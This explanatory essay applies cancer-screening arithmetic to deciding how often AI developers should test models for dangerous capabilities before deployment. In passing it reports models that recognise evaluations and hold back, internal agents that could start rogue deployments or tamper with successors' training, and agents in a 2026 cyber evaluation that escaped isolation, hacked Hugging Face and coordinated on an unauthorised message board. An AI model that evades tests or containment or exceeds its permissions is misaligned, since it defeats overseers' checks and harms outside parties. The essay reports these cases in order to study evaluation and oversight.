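# How often AI models must be tested to catch dangerous capabilities before they are deployed

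## What cancer screening can teach about testing AI models

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack or helping someone build a biological weapon. The companies that develop the most advanced models run these tests at particular points, typically during training and before a release. A model can therefore acquire a dangerous capability between two rounds of tests, and if the next round comes too late, people will already be using the model for important work. How often the tests must run to prevent this depends partly on facts about AI that are hard to obtain. The rest is arithmetic that epidemiologists have worked on since the 1960s, because cancer screening poses much the same problem.

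### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

The simplest tests take little effort. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, the simplest kind compares a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. Both models answer the same automated sets of questions (benchmarks), and if the new one does consistently worse on biology, the developer can usually skip further biology tests. A more demanding test measures one skill that experts regard as a bottleneck. If beginners fail to make biological weapons mainly because they can't do the laboratory work, testers check whether the model can coach a beginner through it. The most realistic tests simulate a large part of an attack from start to finish. Some participants have the model's help and others don't, and the testers compare how well the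 two groups do.

Test results are not much use until someone has decided which ones would be worrying. Developers therefore set thresholds, levels of capability at which they require stronger safeguards. They publish the thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which capabilities a developer tests for, when it tests, and what it will do if it finds those capabilities. Companies began publishing such policies voluntarily in September 2023. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The number more than doubled in 2025, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

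Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic pairs this threshold with automated filters on the model and bounties for outsiders who find ways around them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

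That second level became relevant in August 2026, when a few days of tests on Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, left the company unable to rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) roughly defines these as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI tightened its security controls, began monitoring every use in which Astra acted on its own, and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new controls. It acted because it could no longer be confident that Astra lacked the capability, even though the tests had not proved that Astra had it.

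Developers test at particular points rather than continuously, mostly because the better tests are slow. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons take days. Bottleneck tests on a model near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the early results look bad. Full simulations are so expensive that they may not be feasible for every model. A low benchmark score early in training is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, since the model may have failed only because it has not yet had fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how it responds to requests. Developers can deal with some risks close to release, such as misuse by people with few resources, which mostly becomes a concern once the public has access. Throughout training, some developers do track indicators that are easy to measure, and a sudden jump in one of them is a reason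 to start the slower tests.

### How screening works

Screening means looking for a disease in people who have no known signs of it. The textbook chapter *Screening tests* contrasts this with diagnosis, where a doctor tests somebody who is already ill to find out why. Most people screened are healthy, so false alarms and needless treatment are a bigger worry than in diagnosis.

A cancer that eventually causes symptoms passes through three phases. At first it is too small for a screening test to find. Then the test can find it, but the patient has no symptoms yet. Finally it causes symptoms and the patient goes to a doctor. Screening works in the middle phase, whose length epidemiologists call the sojourn time.

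Suppose that a mammogram could first have shown a woman's tumour in January 2024, and that without screening she would have noticed a lump in January 2026. The two years between those dates are the sojourn time. If a mammogram in July 2024 shows the tumour, her doctors learn of it eighteen months earlier, and those eighteen months are the lead time. *Quantifying the duration of the preclinical detectable phase in cancer screening* (Geurts, Aarts and colleagues, 2022) describes the sojourn time as the potential gain from screening and the lead time as the actual gain.

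Mammograms also miss tumours. A test's sensitivity is the probability that it comes out positive when a detectable cancer is present. Most models of screening treat sensitivity as constant, though it is presumably lower for a tumour that has only just become detectable. If the July 2024 mammogram misses the woman's tumour and her next appointment is in July 2026, she will find the lump before then. Doctors call a cancer like this, found through symptoms between screenings, an interval cancer.

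An interval cancer can also occur when the test makes no mistake at all. A fast tumour might become detectable in August 2024, a month after a perfectly accurate mammogram, and cause symptoms by the following spring. The difference matters to anyone who runs a screening programme. A more sensitive test would have helped the woman with the slow tumour, who had an appointment at the right time. The woman with the fast tumour needed an earlier appointment. (Slow tumours offer screening more chances than fast ones, so regular tests find a disproportionate share of them, an effect that epidemiologists call length bias.)

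### How long tumours stay detectable

Nobody can observe a sojourn time directly. Doctors know when they diagnosed a cancer but not when a test could first have found it, and once they have found it they treat it, so they never see how it would have developed. Researchers have to infer the sojourn time from counts of cases. The simplest method uses an old relation, which *A note on the catch-up time method* applies to prostate screening:

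P = I × μ

Here P is the prevalence of hidden but detectable cancer, I is the share of the population in whom cancer would appear each year without screening, and μ is the mean sojourn time. If a first round of screening finds 3 cancers per 1,000 women, and 2 per 1,000 would normally develop symptoms each year, the mean sojourn time is 3 divided by 2, or 1.5 years.

Those invented numbers assume a perfect test. If the test finds only three quarters of the cancers, the true prevalence is 4 per 1,000 and the mean sojourn time is 2 years. If it finds half, the mean sojourn time is 3 years. A researcher who has only the detection rate therefore can't distinguish a good test and a short sojourn time from a poor test and a long one.

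Real estimates show how much this matters. Geurts and colleagues reviewed 34 estimation methods and found 14 estimates for breast cancer that all used data from one American trial, which offered annual mammograms and breast examinations to women aged 40 to 64. The simplest method, which assumes a perfect test, gave 1.3 to 1.8 years. The others gave 1.2 to 3.0 years, with sensitivities between 59% and 90%. (The review's abstract gives 2 to 7 years for the same trial, but that doesn't fit the results section or the averages of 1.6 and 2.0 years in the discussion, so the shorter figures are probably right.) For bowel cancer, one method gave about 2 years with a sensitivity of 75%, while two others gave about 5 years with a sensitivity of 50% from the same French screening data.

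Mean sojourn time varies far more between cancers. *Mean sojourn time, overdiagnosis, and reduction in advanced stage prostate cancer* estimates it at 11.3 to 12.6 years for prostate cancer in men aged 50 to 69, so even infrequent testing has several chances to detect a typical tumour. *Modelling the overdiagnosis of breast cancer due to mammography screening* estimates it at just under a year for breast cancer in British women in their forties, and therefore recommends annual screening for that age group.

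Ovarian cancer is the discouraging case. *Can ovarian cancer screening work?*, a secondary analysis of a British trial, estimates that one type of ovarian cancer is detectable at an early stage for an average of only three and a half months (0.29 years). It then spends about a year and a half at a late stage before it causes symptoms. The better of the trial's two screening methods had an estimated sensitivity of 100%, though a second analysis put it at about 86% for early tumours. High sensitivity hardly helps if appointments are a year apart, because most of the tumours will pass through the early stage between appointments.

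The sojourn time also depends on what the test looks for. Bowel cancers often begin as polyps, growths that have not yet turned malignant. *Screening colonoscopy and flexible sigmoidoscopy for reduction of colorectal cancer incidence* estimates that the polyp phase lasts up to ten years, while an invasive cancer stays hidden for only one or two. A test that can find polyps therefore gives a doctor much more time to act than one that detects only invasive cancer. Similarly, a test that picks up early signs of a capability gives an AI developer more time than one that detects only the fully developed capability.

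### From tumours to models

The AI counterpart of the sojourn time is the detectable window, which runs from when a test could first reveal a capability to when someone puts the model to consequential use. Consequential use takes the place of symptoms because after that point it is too late to find the capability early. People can disagree about exactly when the window opens and closes, even for a developer that tests every model before release. The other terms correspond as follows.

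| Cancer screening | AI testing |
|---|---|
| The tumour becomes detectable | A test could first reveal the capability |
| Symptoms appear | Someone puts the model to consequential use |
| Sojourn time | Detectable window |
| Round of screening | Round of dangerous-capability evaluations |
| Time between appointments | Interval between rounds of tests |
| Sensitivity of the screening test | Sensitivity: the probability that one round reveals a capability that is present |
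| Share of cancers that screening finds before symptoms | Catch rate: the share of dangerous capabilities that testing finds before the window closes |
| Lead time | Lead time: how long before the window closes the developer finds the capability |
| Interval cancer | Missed case: a capability that reaches use without any test finding it |
| Treatment | Safeguards |
| Time from the test to the start of treatment | Response time: the time needed to finish a test, interpret it and put safeguards in place |

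Finding a dangerous capability is fully useful only if the lead time is longer than the response time. A developer that finds one a week before consequential use begins but needs a month to build safeguards has to delay the release or go ahead without them.

Given the window in which a case is detectable, the interval between tests and the tests' sensitivity, screening theory gives the share of cases that a schedule will catch. The calculation is the same for tumours and AI capabilities, but the inputs for AI have to come from evidence about AI. Knowing that breast tumours stay detectable for a year or two doesn't help estimate how long a capability for cyberattacks will. Nobody seems to have published a full application of screening theory to AI evaluation, although some researchers have modelled detection lag, the delay between a model crossing a threshold and the evaluator recognising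 it.

The arithmetic also has to allow for two differences. Screening programmes follow large numbers of people, while a developer tests a few models. If a programme catches 80% of cancers, four in five patients with cancer benefit. For a developer whose model has one dangerous capability, the same rate means a one-in-five chance of missing it and giving everyone with access to the model access to the capability. Doctors can also count most interval cancers, because the patients fall ill and come to them, whereas someone could misuse a model without anybody tracing the harm back to it.

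Tumours grow continuously, but AI models are developed in versions, so a capability may be absent from one version and well past the threshold in the next, with no tested model in between that showed it partly developed. A finished model can also become more capable in practice as people discover better prompts and tools, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that abilities out of reach at launch may become achievable months later. Developers do have one advantage over doctors, who cannot delay a patient's symptoms. They choose the release date, which gives them some control over when the window for catching a dangerous capability before deployment closes.

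Unlike a tumour, an AI model may react to being tested. In April 2025 the Forum thought that models deliberately underperforming without being prompted to did not yet appear to be a significant risk. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reported that some models show awareness of being evaluated, that AI systems may change their behaviour when they recognise a test, and that this erodes trust in some of the results. Anthropic also expects that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. A repeat mammogram has a better chance of finding a missed tumour because the tumour has grown since the first one. Repeating tests more often would not help in the same way with a model that recognises them and holds back, because it could pass every time.

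## Deciding when the detectable window opens and closes

To work out how often to test a model, evaluators first have to establish when its detectable window opens and closes. These two points have fairly obvious meanings for a tumour, but somebody has to define them for an AI model. Depending on the definitions, the same model can have a window of nine months or no window at all.

### When a test could first reveal a capability

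The earliest candidate for the window's opening is the first checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) that could pass a test by showing the dangerous capability. This is the closest match to the sojourn time. Unlike a doctor, who can't go back and scan last year's tumour, a developer that finds a capability in May can test the checkpoints from March and April to see when it began. If the 1 April checkpoint fails and the 15 April checkpoint passes, the window opened between those dates. However, an early checkpoint may fail only because it lacks fine-tuning.

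The end of training is a convenient point to mark the window's opening, because everyone knows the date and the testers have one finished model to work on. But if tests on a checkpoint could have revealed the capability six weeks earlier, this definition leaves out six weeks in which the developer could have started on safeguards.

The window should probably open at the first checkpoint where a test with good elicitation could have found the capability, with poor elicitation accounted for in the estimate of the test's sensitivity. Elicitation means the prompting, tools and extra training that bring out a model's full ability in a test. A developer could also wait to open the window until it has good elicitation, since testers who need three weeks to build the tools couldn't really have found the capability sooner. But the window would then depend on the testers as well as the model, and the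 sensitivity estimate already allows for weak testers. A developer that opens the window late because of poor elicitation, and also lowers its sensitivity estimate for the same reason, counts one weakness twice.

### When it becomes too late

For many dangers, the window closes at public release. A stranger who wants help with a cyberattack, for example, can't get it from a model that nobody outside the company can use. But the essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from the independent AI evaluation group METR, describes three dangers that don't require a release: outsiders could steal the model, employees could misuse it, and the model could pursue goals that its developers never intended, for instance by sabotaging their research or copying itself to computers they don't control.

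Employees can misuse a model once the developer starts using it in its own work, which is called internal deployment. A model that acts on unintended goals could do harm earlier, as soon as testers let it run as an agent in a test environment. Theft is hard to date because it can happen at any time once training has produced the weights, the numbers that make up the model. METR points out that this makes training harder to undo than deployment. A company can shut down a service, but the weights can still be stolen for as long as the company keeps them.

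The latest possible closing date is the day the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. After that, the developer can't withdraw the model, and users can strip out the safeguards. Some companies never publish weights. If a company publishes them on launch day, this closing date is the same as the launch date.

A hypothetical model shows how much depends on these choices. In week 0, a checkpoint is first able to pass a test for serious cyberattacks. In week 3, engineers run a later checkpoint as an agent in a test environment. Training ends in week 4 and most employees get the model in week 6, but the testers don't have good elicitation until week 7. The public gets access in week 15, and the developer publishes the weights in week 41.

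| Window opens | Closes at use in a test environment (week 3) | Closes at internal deployment (week 6) | Closes at public release (week 15) | Closes at release of weights (week 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First capable checkpoint (week 0) | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 15 weeks | 41 weeks |
| End of training (week 4) | None | 2 weeks | 11 weeks | 37 weeks |
| Good elicitation (week 7) | None | None | 8 weeks | 34 weeks |

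"None" means that the window closes before it opens, so no testing schedule could find the capability in time. Elsewhere in the table, the schedule matters. A developer that runs a quick and perfectly accurate test every 13 weeks is certain to find the capability in a 15-week window. If the window lasts six weeks and can open at any point between rounds, the developer will miss the capability more often than not. A developer could therefore make its schedule look much better by choosing a later closing date, without running any more tests.

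### Why not just test every model before release?

Someone in charge of releases might argue that the speed at which capabilities emerge doesn't matter if a company tests every model before release and holds back any that fail. A capability that emerged slowly over a year and one that emerged suddenly would both face the same test, and no model would be released untested between rounds because a round comes before every release. On this view, the company doesn't need a theory of how often to test.

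Many industries work this way. METR mentions crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices, all products that mainly endanger their users. METR also accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms from AI and is probably necessary. If the worry is that a beginner will use a public chatbot to help make a biological weapon, the objection is mostly right. The company can withhold the model until its safeguards are ready, and the remaining concern is whether the test was good enough.

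But the objection holds only if nothing serious happens before release and the model gains no dangerous capabilities afterwards, and both assumptions are weak.

### How long companies use models before the public does

Developers use their best models internally before releasing them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't yet have made such a deployment highly robust, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

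These models may also have had less testing than the public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that internal models haven't necessarily gone through much safety testing and that developers sometimes run them without safeguards. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) also reports that Chan doubts the tests companies publish before a release reflect where they have used the model. Chan was speaking generally and gave no figures.

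The length of the head start can be estimated for one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) charts the company's public and internal models by their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it. In November 2026, Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compared the best internal model with the best public model on each day from late February to late September and found that the internal model was ahead by about 5 points on average.

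To turn points into months, one needs to know how fast the scores are rising. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the recent trend on METR's chart as 29 points a year, which gives:

5 points ÷ 29 points a year × 12 months a year ≈ 2.1 months

So the public was about nine weeks behind Anthropic's staff. The invented model above has the same nine-week gap between internal deployment and public release. Under other assumptions, Brinton gets gaps of 4.5 and 5.4 points, or 1.9 and 2.2 months.

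The growth rate is the less certain input. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores have lately risen at 1.9 times their earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If 29 points a year corresponds to the central estimate, that interval implies growth of about 23 to 43 points a year and a gap of 1.4 to 2.6 months.

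The two-month gap is an average for one company over seven months, based on two people's readings of a chart. Individual models differ, and dprkay notes two cases in which an internal model was only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress, ahead of a public model with the same date. The average also excludes any time when only a small team had the model. A company with a similar gap that tested only just before public release would leave its employees using an untested model for about two months, though Anthropic may well test its models before staff get them.

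Testing earlier would address much of the problem with internal deployment. METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and a compulsory wait before internal use would give them time to do it. Brinton would go further and let companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research, which would nearly close the gap. But an earlier test is harder to schedule than a test before release, because a launch happens on a particular day, while internal use often spreads from a few researchers to a team and then to the whole company. The model may have been doing serious work for weeks before anyone calls its use widespread.

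### Capabilities that appear after release

A model can also pass an honest test and become dangerous after release, sometimes without any change to its weights. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, lists several ways this can happen. The developer may connect the model to new tools such as web search, let it process longer documents, or allow customers to fine-tune it. Outsiders may also find ways to improve its performance, for instance by building better software for running it as an agent. UK AISI therefore suggests testing at intervals throughout a model's life.

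If the developer makes the change itself, it can treat the new feature as a new release and test again first, so the objection still holds. But it can't make sure a test comes before changes that other people make. Suppose a company releases a model in January after a clean test. In April, someone outside the company publishes an agent program that raises the model's cyberattack capability above the threshold, and users adopt it within days. If the company next tests the model in July, people will have had the capability for about three months before the company knows.

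Here the detectable window may last only a few days, from when the program appears to when somebody uses it for an attack. Few testing schedules could catch the new capability in time. But frequent tests would still limit the damage, since a company that retests monthly finds out in May at the latest and can add safeguards to the service it runs, though not to weights that people have already downloaded.

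A developer can reduce the problem by testing more aggressively before release, using the sort of tools it expects users to have in six months. This helps to the extent that its testers predict those tools correctly. The problem is also a good reason to be stricter before publishing weights than before launching a service.

### Harm during testing

The objection is hardest to defend when harm happens before anyone has decided whether to release the model. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's technical report, it ran the models in an environment designed to keep them off the internet and disabled some safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. The models got round the isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some of OpenAI's own. OpenAI had not intended this,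 and describes it as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation. A research model used only within the company was responsible for much of the activity. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that about a month before the first alert, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and other agents going online without permission. The alert came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity. Staff traced the activity to agents using the board to move through the network, and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

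Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta also said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing. According to Gioino, Anthropic's models broke into three companies while running without the safety monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model, even though it did most of the work in the breach.

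A test before release comes too late for an incident like this, and a test before internal deployment might too, because here the consequences came from the test itself. To find out whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, testers have to let it try something close to one, and if the test environment isn't fully contained, the attempt may be a real attack. A developer therefore needs some idea of how capable a model is before running the most realistic tests. Cheap tests on earlier checkpoints can provide that and show how secure the environment needs to be.

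OpenAI's models were already being watched closely enough for people to notice the problem, and at least a month passed between the first signs and the break-ins. In screening terms, OpenAI had some lead time and didn't use it. Testing more often would have produced more warnings, but those alone wouldn't have helped if the person on call still let the evaluation run.

The date when the window closes has to depend on the kind of danger. For capabilities that are dangerous only if outsiders use them, public release is a reasonable closing date as long as the weights are secure. For harm that a model could do through its own actions, it is safer to close the window when the model first runs as an agent in any environment it might escape. If a developer wants a single date for planning, the start of internal deployment is a reasonable choice, provided the developer handles risky tests separately.

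### Putting outside evaluators inside the company

A window that closes early is a problem for outside evaluators, who until recently often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of covertly working against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the company developing the model, with the same access as employees.

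Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing only the final checkpoint isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may come during internal deployment, when a model could tamper with the training of its successor. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. And much of the risk depends on the company rather than the model, including whether the company monitors every use and how its staff respond to worrying behaviour. The decision to continue the evaluation in June is an example of this last problem, and no test of a finished model would have revealed it.

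The argument about timing is hard to dispute, at least for a research model that never reached the public. It is less clear whether embedded evaluators would have prevented the incident. OpenAI's own staff had all the access they needed, and they saw the signs. An outsider might have judged the signs differently, but would also have needed enough influence to get the evaluation stopped. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators' findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Apollo also has an interest in promoting embedded evaluation, since it hopes to do this work itself.

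More than 100 people have also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking companies to bring in several organisations that control what they publish and whose pay doesn't depend on what they find. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying models during training, testing and internal deployment. METR will examine checkpoints from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success, which opens the window for outsiders well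 before the final checkpoint.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo, for example, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Anthropic similarly redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Evaluators can still find a capability under such restrictions, but it is harder for anyone else to check their conclusion.

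Embedded evaluators also leave when their assignment ends. METR designed its study of internal models to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies were releasing. It tentatively planned the next study for late 2026, more than six months after the first. If the gap between internal and public models is about two months, a new model could reach a company's staff and then the public before METR returned.

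## Estimating how fast capabilities emerge

A developer can determine exactly when a detectable window opened and closed only after it has closed, by testing old checkpoints. Anyone setting a testing schedule must estimate the window beforehand, based on how fast models are improving and how weak a form of the capability the tests can detect.

### From a growth rate to a window

Suppose that a developer's models double in some ability every D months. Its tests first register the ability at level a, and its threshold is at a higher level, b. After t months the ability has grown from a to a × 2^(t/D), so it reaches b when:

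t = D × log2(b/a)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to reach the threshold. If the threshold is four times the level at which tests first detect the ability, models reach it after two doublings. That takes 14 months if the doubling time is 7 months, and 7 months if it is 3.5 months.

A more sensitive test adds less time to the window when progress is fast. One that can detect the ability at half the previous level adds one doubling time, which is 7 months in the slow case and 3.5 months in the fast one.

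The formula counts only the time until a model crosses the threshold, but the window lasts until somebody puts the model to consequential use. If a danger depends on public release, and the company releases each model two months after it crosses the threshold, the window is two months longer than the formula gives. The formula also assumes that the developer steadily produces slightly better versions. Ability might double every few months across a developer's successive checkpoints and models, but it doesn't within a single finished model.

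### Time horizons

The formula requires a scale on which a model's ability can double. Benchmark percentages don't work, because a model that scores 60% can't double its score. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed a scale without a ceiling, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

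METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR has a suite of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and records how long they take. It then runs the agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the agent has a predicted 50% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled professional two hours. The agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

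In 2025, METR estimated that AI models' time horizon doubled about every 7 months. More recent estimates are shorter. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4 months for the chart that METR updated in November 2026. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to a separate machine-learning benchmark, gives 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8. On that benchmark, the horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 (June 2023) to nearly 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

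These doubling times seem fairly reliable, more so than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

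Such an error cancels out if it multiplies both a and b, since only their ratio matters, but not if the threshold comes from another source. Suppose experts judge that a certain attack would take a skilled person 40 hours, and the developer wants to know when its models' horizon will reach that length. If the measured horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the estimated date will be off by about five months (1.2 doublings at four months each).

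The same proportional increase in time horizon may also be harder at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and the formula gives about 13 months for each if D is four months. A developer should estimate D from the part of the scale between a and b, even if that leaves only a few models to fit.

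### How much progress has sped up

The best evidence on how fast capabilities emerge inside a company comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free for the work.

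METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Other ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It says the lower number could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, 1.9 overstates the acceleration.

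A window that would have lasted eight months at the old rate illustrates the effect on a testing schedule, assuming each point on the index represents the same proportional gain in ability.

| Speed relative to the old rate | Length of the window |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 5.7 months |
| 1.5 times (bottom of the 95% interval for Anthropic) | 5.3 months |
| 1.9 times (central estimate for Anthropic) | 4.2 months |
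| 2.8 times (top of the 95% interval for Anthropic) | 2.9 months |

Outsiders can't do much to narrow this range because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Publishing everything might not have settled the estimate, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

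People also disagree about whether the acceleration will continue. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must have sped up individual researchers by far more than a factor of two, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which hasn't grown any faster. Cotra estimates that researchers must work perhaps ten times as fast to double the overall pace. If better models speed them up further, the doubling time will keep shrinking.

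The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that Anthropic's models may have started improving faster in late 2025 because they got the same one-off boost that OpenAI's had a year earlier. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. If each company sped up only once for this reason, there is no particular reason to expect the pace to double again.

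METR's position is partly compatible with this, since it accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The public data aren't enough to tell which account is right, but the difference is small over a window of two doublings. If D is now four months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, two doublings take 7.6 months instead of 8. The difference matters more to a developer planning for a distant threshold, because six doublings take 18.7 months instead of 24. Under either account, it would be a mistake to keep using a doubling time from 2025.

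### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR update, 20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Part of the difficulty is that METR was running out of long tasks. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. By May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. When a model completes almost every task in the suite, evaluators have few failures to fit the curve to.

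Adding longer tasks is expensive because it means paying several experts to spend days on each one, and some will fail. When nobody succeeds, METR has to estimate the human time another way. ErnestScribbler also worries that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks, a bias that only METR has the data to check. This bias would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and so make progress look slower than it is.

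The November update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, where success is partly a matter of judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Coding and mathematics have improved faster partly because a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning much easier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

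*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time in real work with the length that benchmark scores would imply, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The implied length is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If each doubling takes four months, models would reach a given level in real research about 20 months after reaching it on benchmarks, and later still if the gap is growing, as Naam argues.

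That would be reassuring for a capability such as running a research programme, since a benchmark would give more than a year's warning. It is less reassuring for cyberattacks, because an attacker can choose a suitable target, check automatically whether the attack worked, and try again if it didn't. These conditions are closer to the benchmark's than to those of a day's work at OpenAI, so a developer should probably use the benchmark's faster timeline for cyber capabilities and not count on the extra 20 months.

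### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Direct measurements of cyber capability also show short doubling times. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer figure covers progress since late 2024 and is based on the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's main measure. Later models exceeded UK AISI's projections. Muhammad Yahya Patel, a security adviser quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, put the institute's latest figure at four months.

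UK AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. An attacker with more money could let a model work for longer, so the horizons may understate what the model could do in an attack.

These doubling times produce very different windows, even for the same gap between what the tests can register and the threshold:

| Doubling time | Twofold gap | Fourfold gap | Eightfold gap |
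|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (UK AISI on cyber, November 2025) | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 7 months (METR, 2025) | 7 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| 4.7 months (UK AISI on cyber, February 2026) | 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 14.1 months |
| 4 months (METR's chart before the November 2026 update) | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |

A developer that set its cyber testing schedule in November 2025 for a fourfold gap would have expected to have 16 months. Three months later, the estimate had fallen to 9.4 months. The schedule would have been badly out of date even if the developer's own tests and thresholds had not changed.

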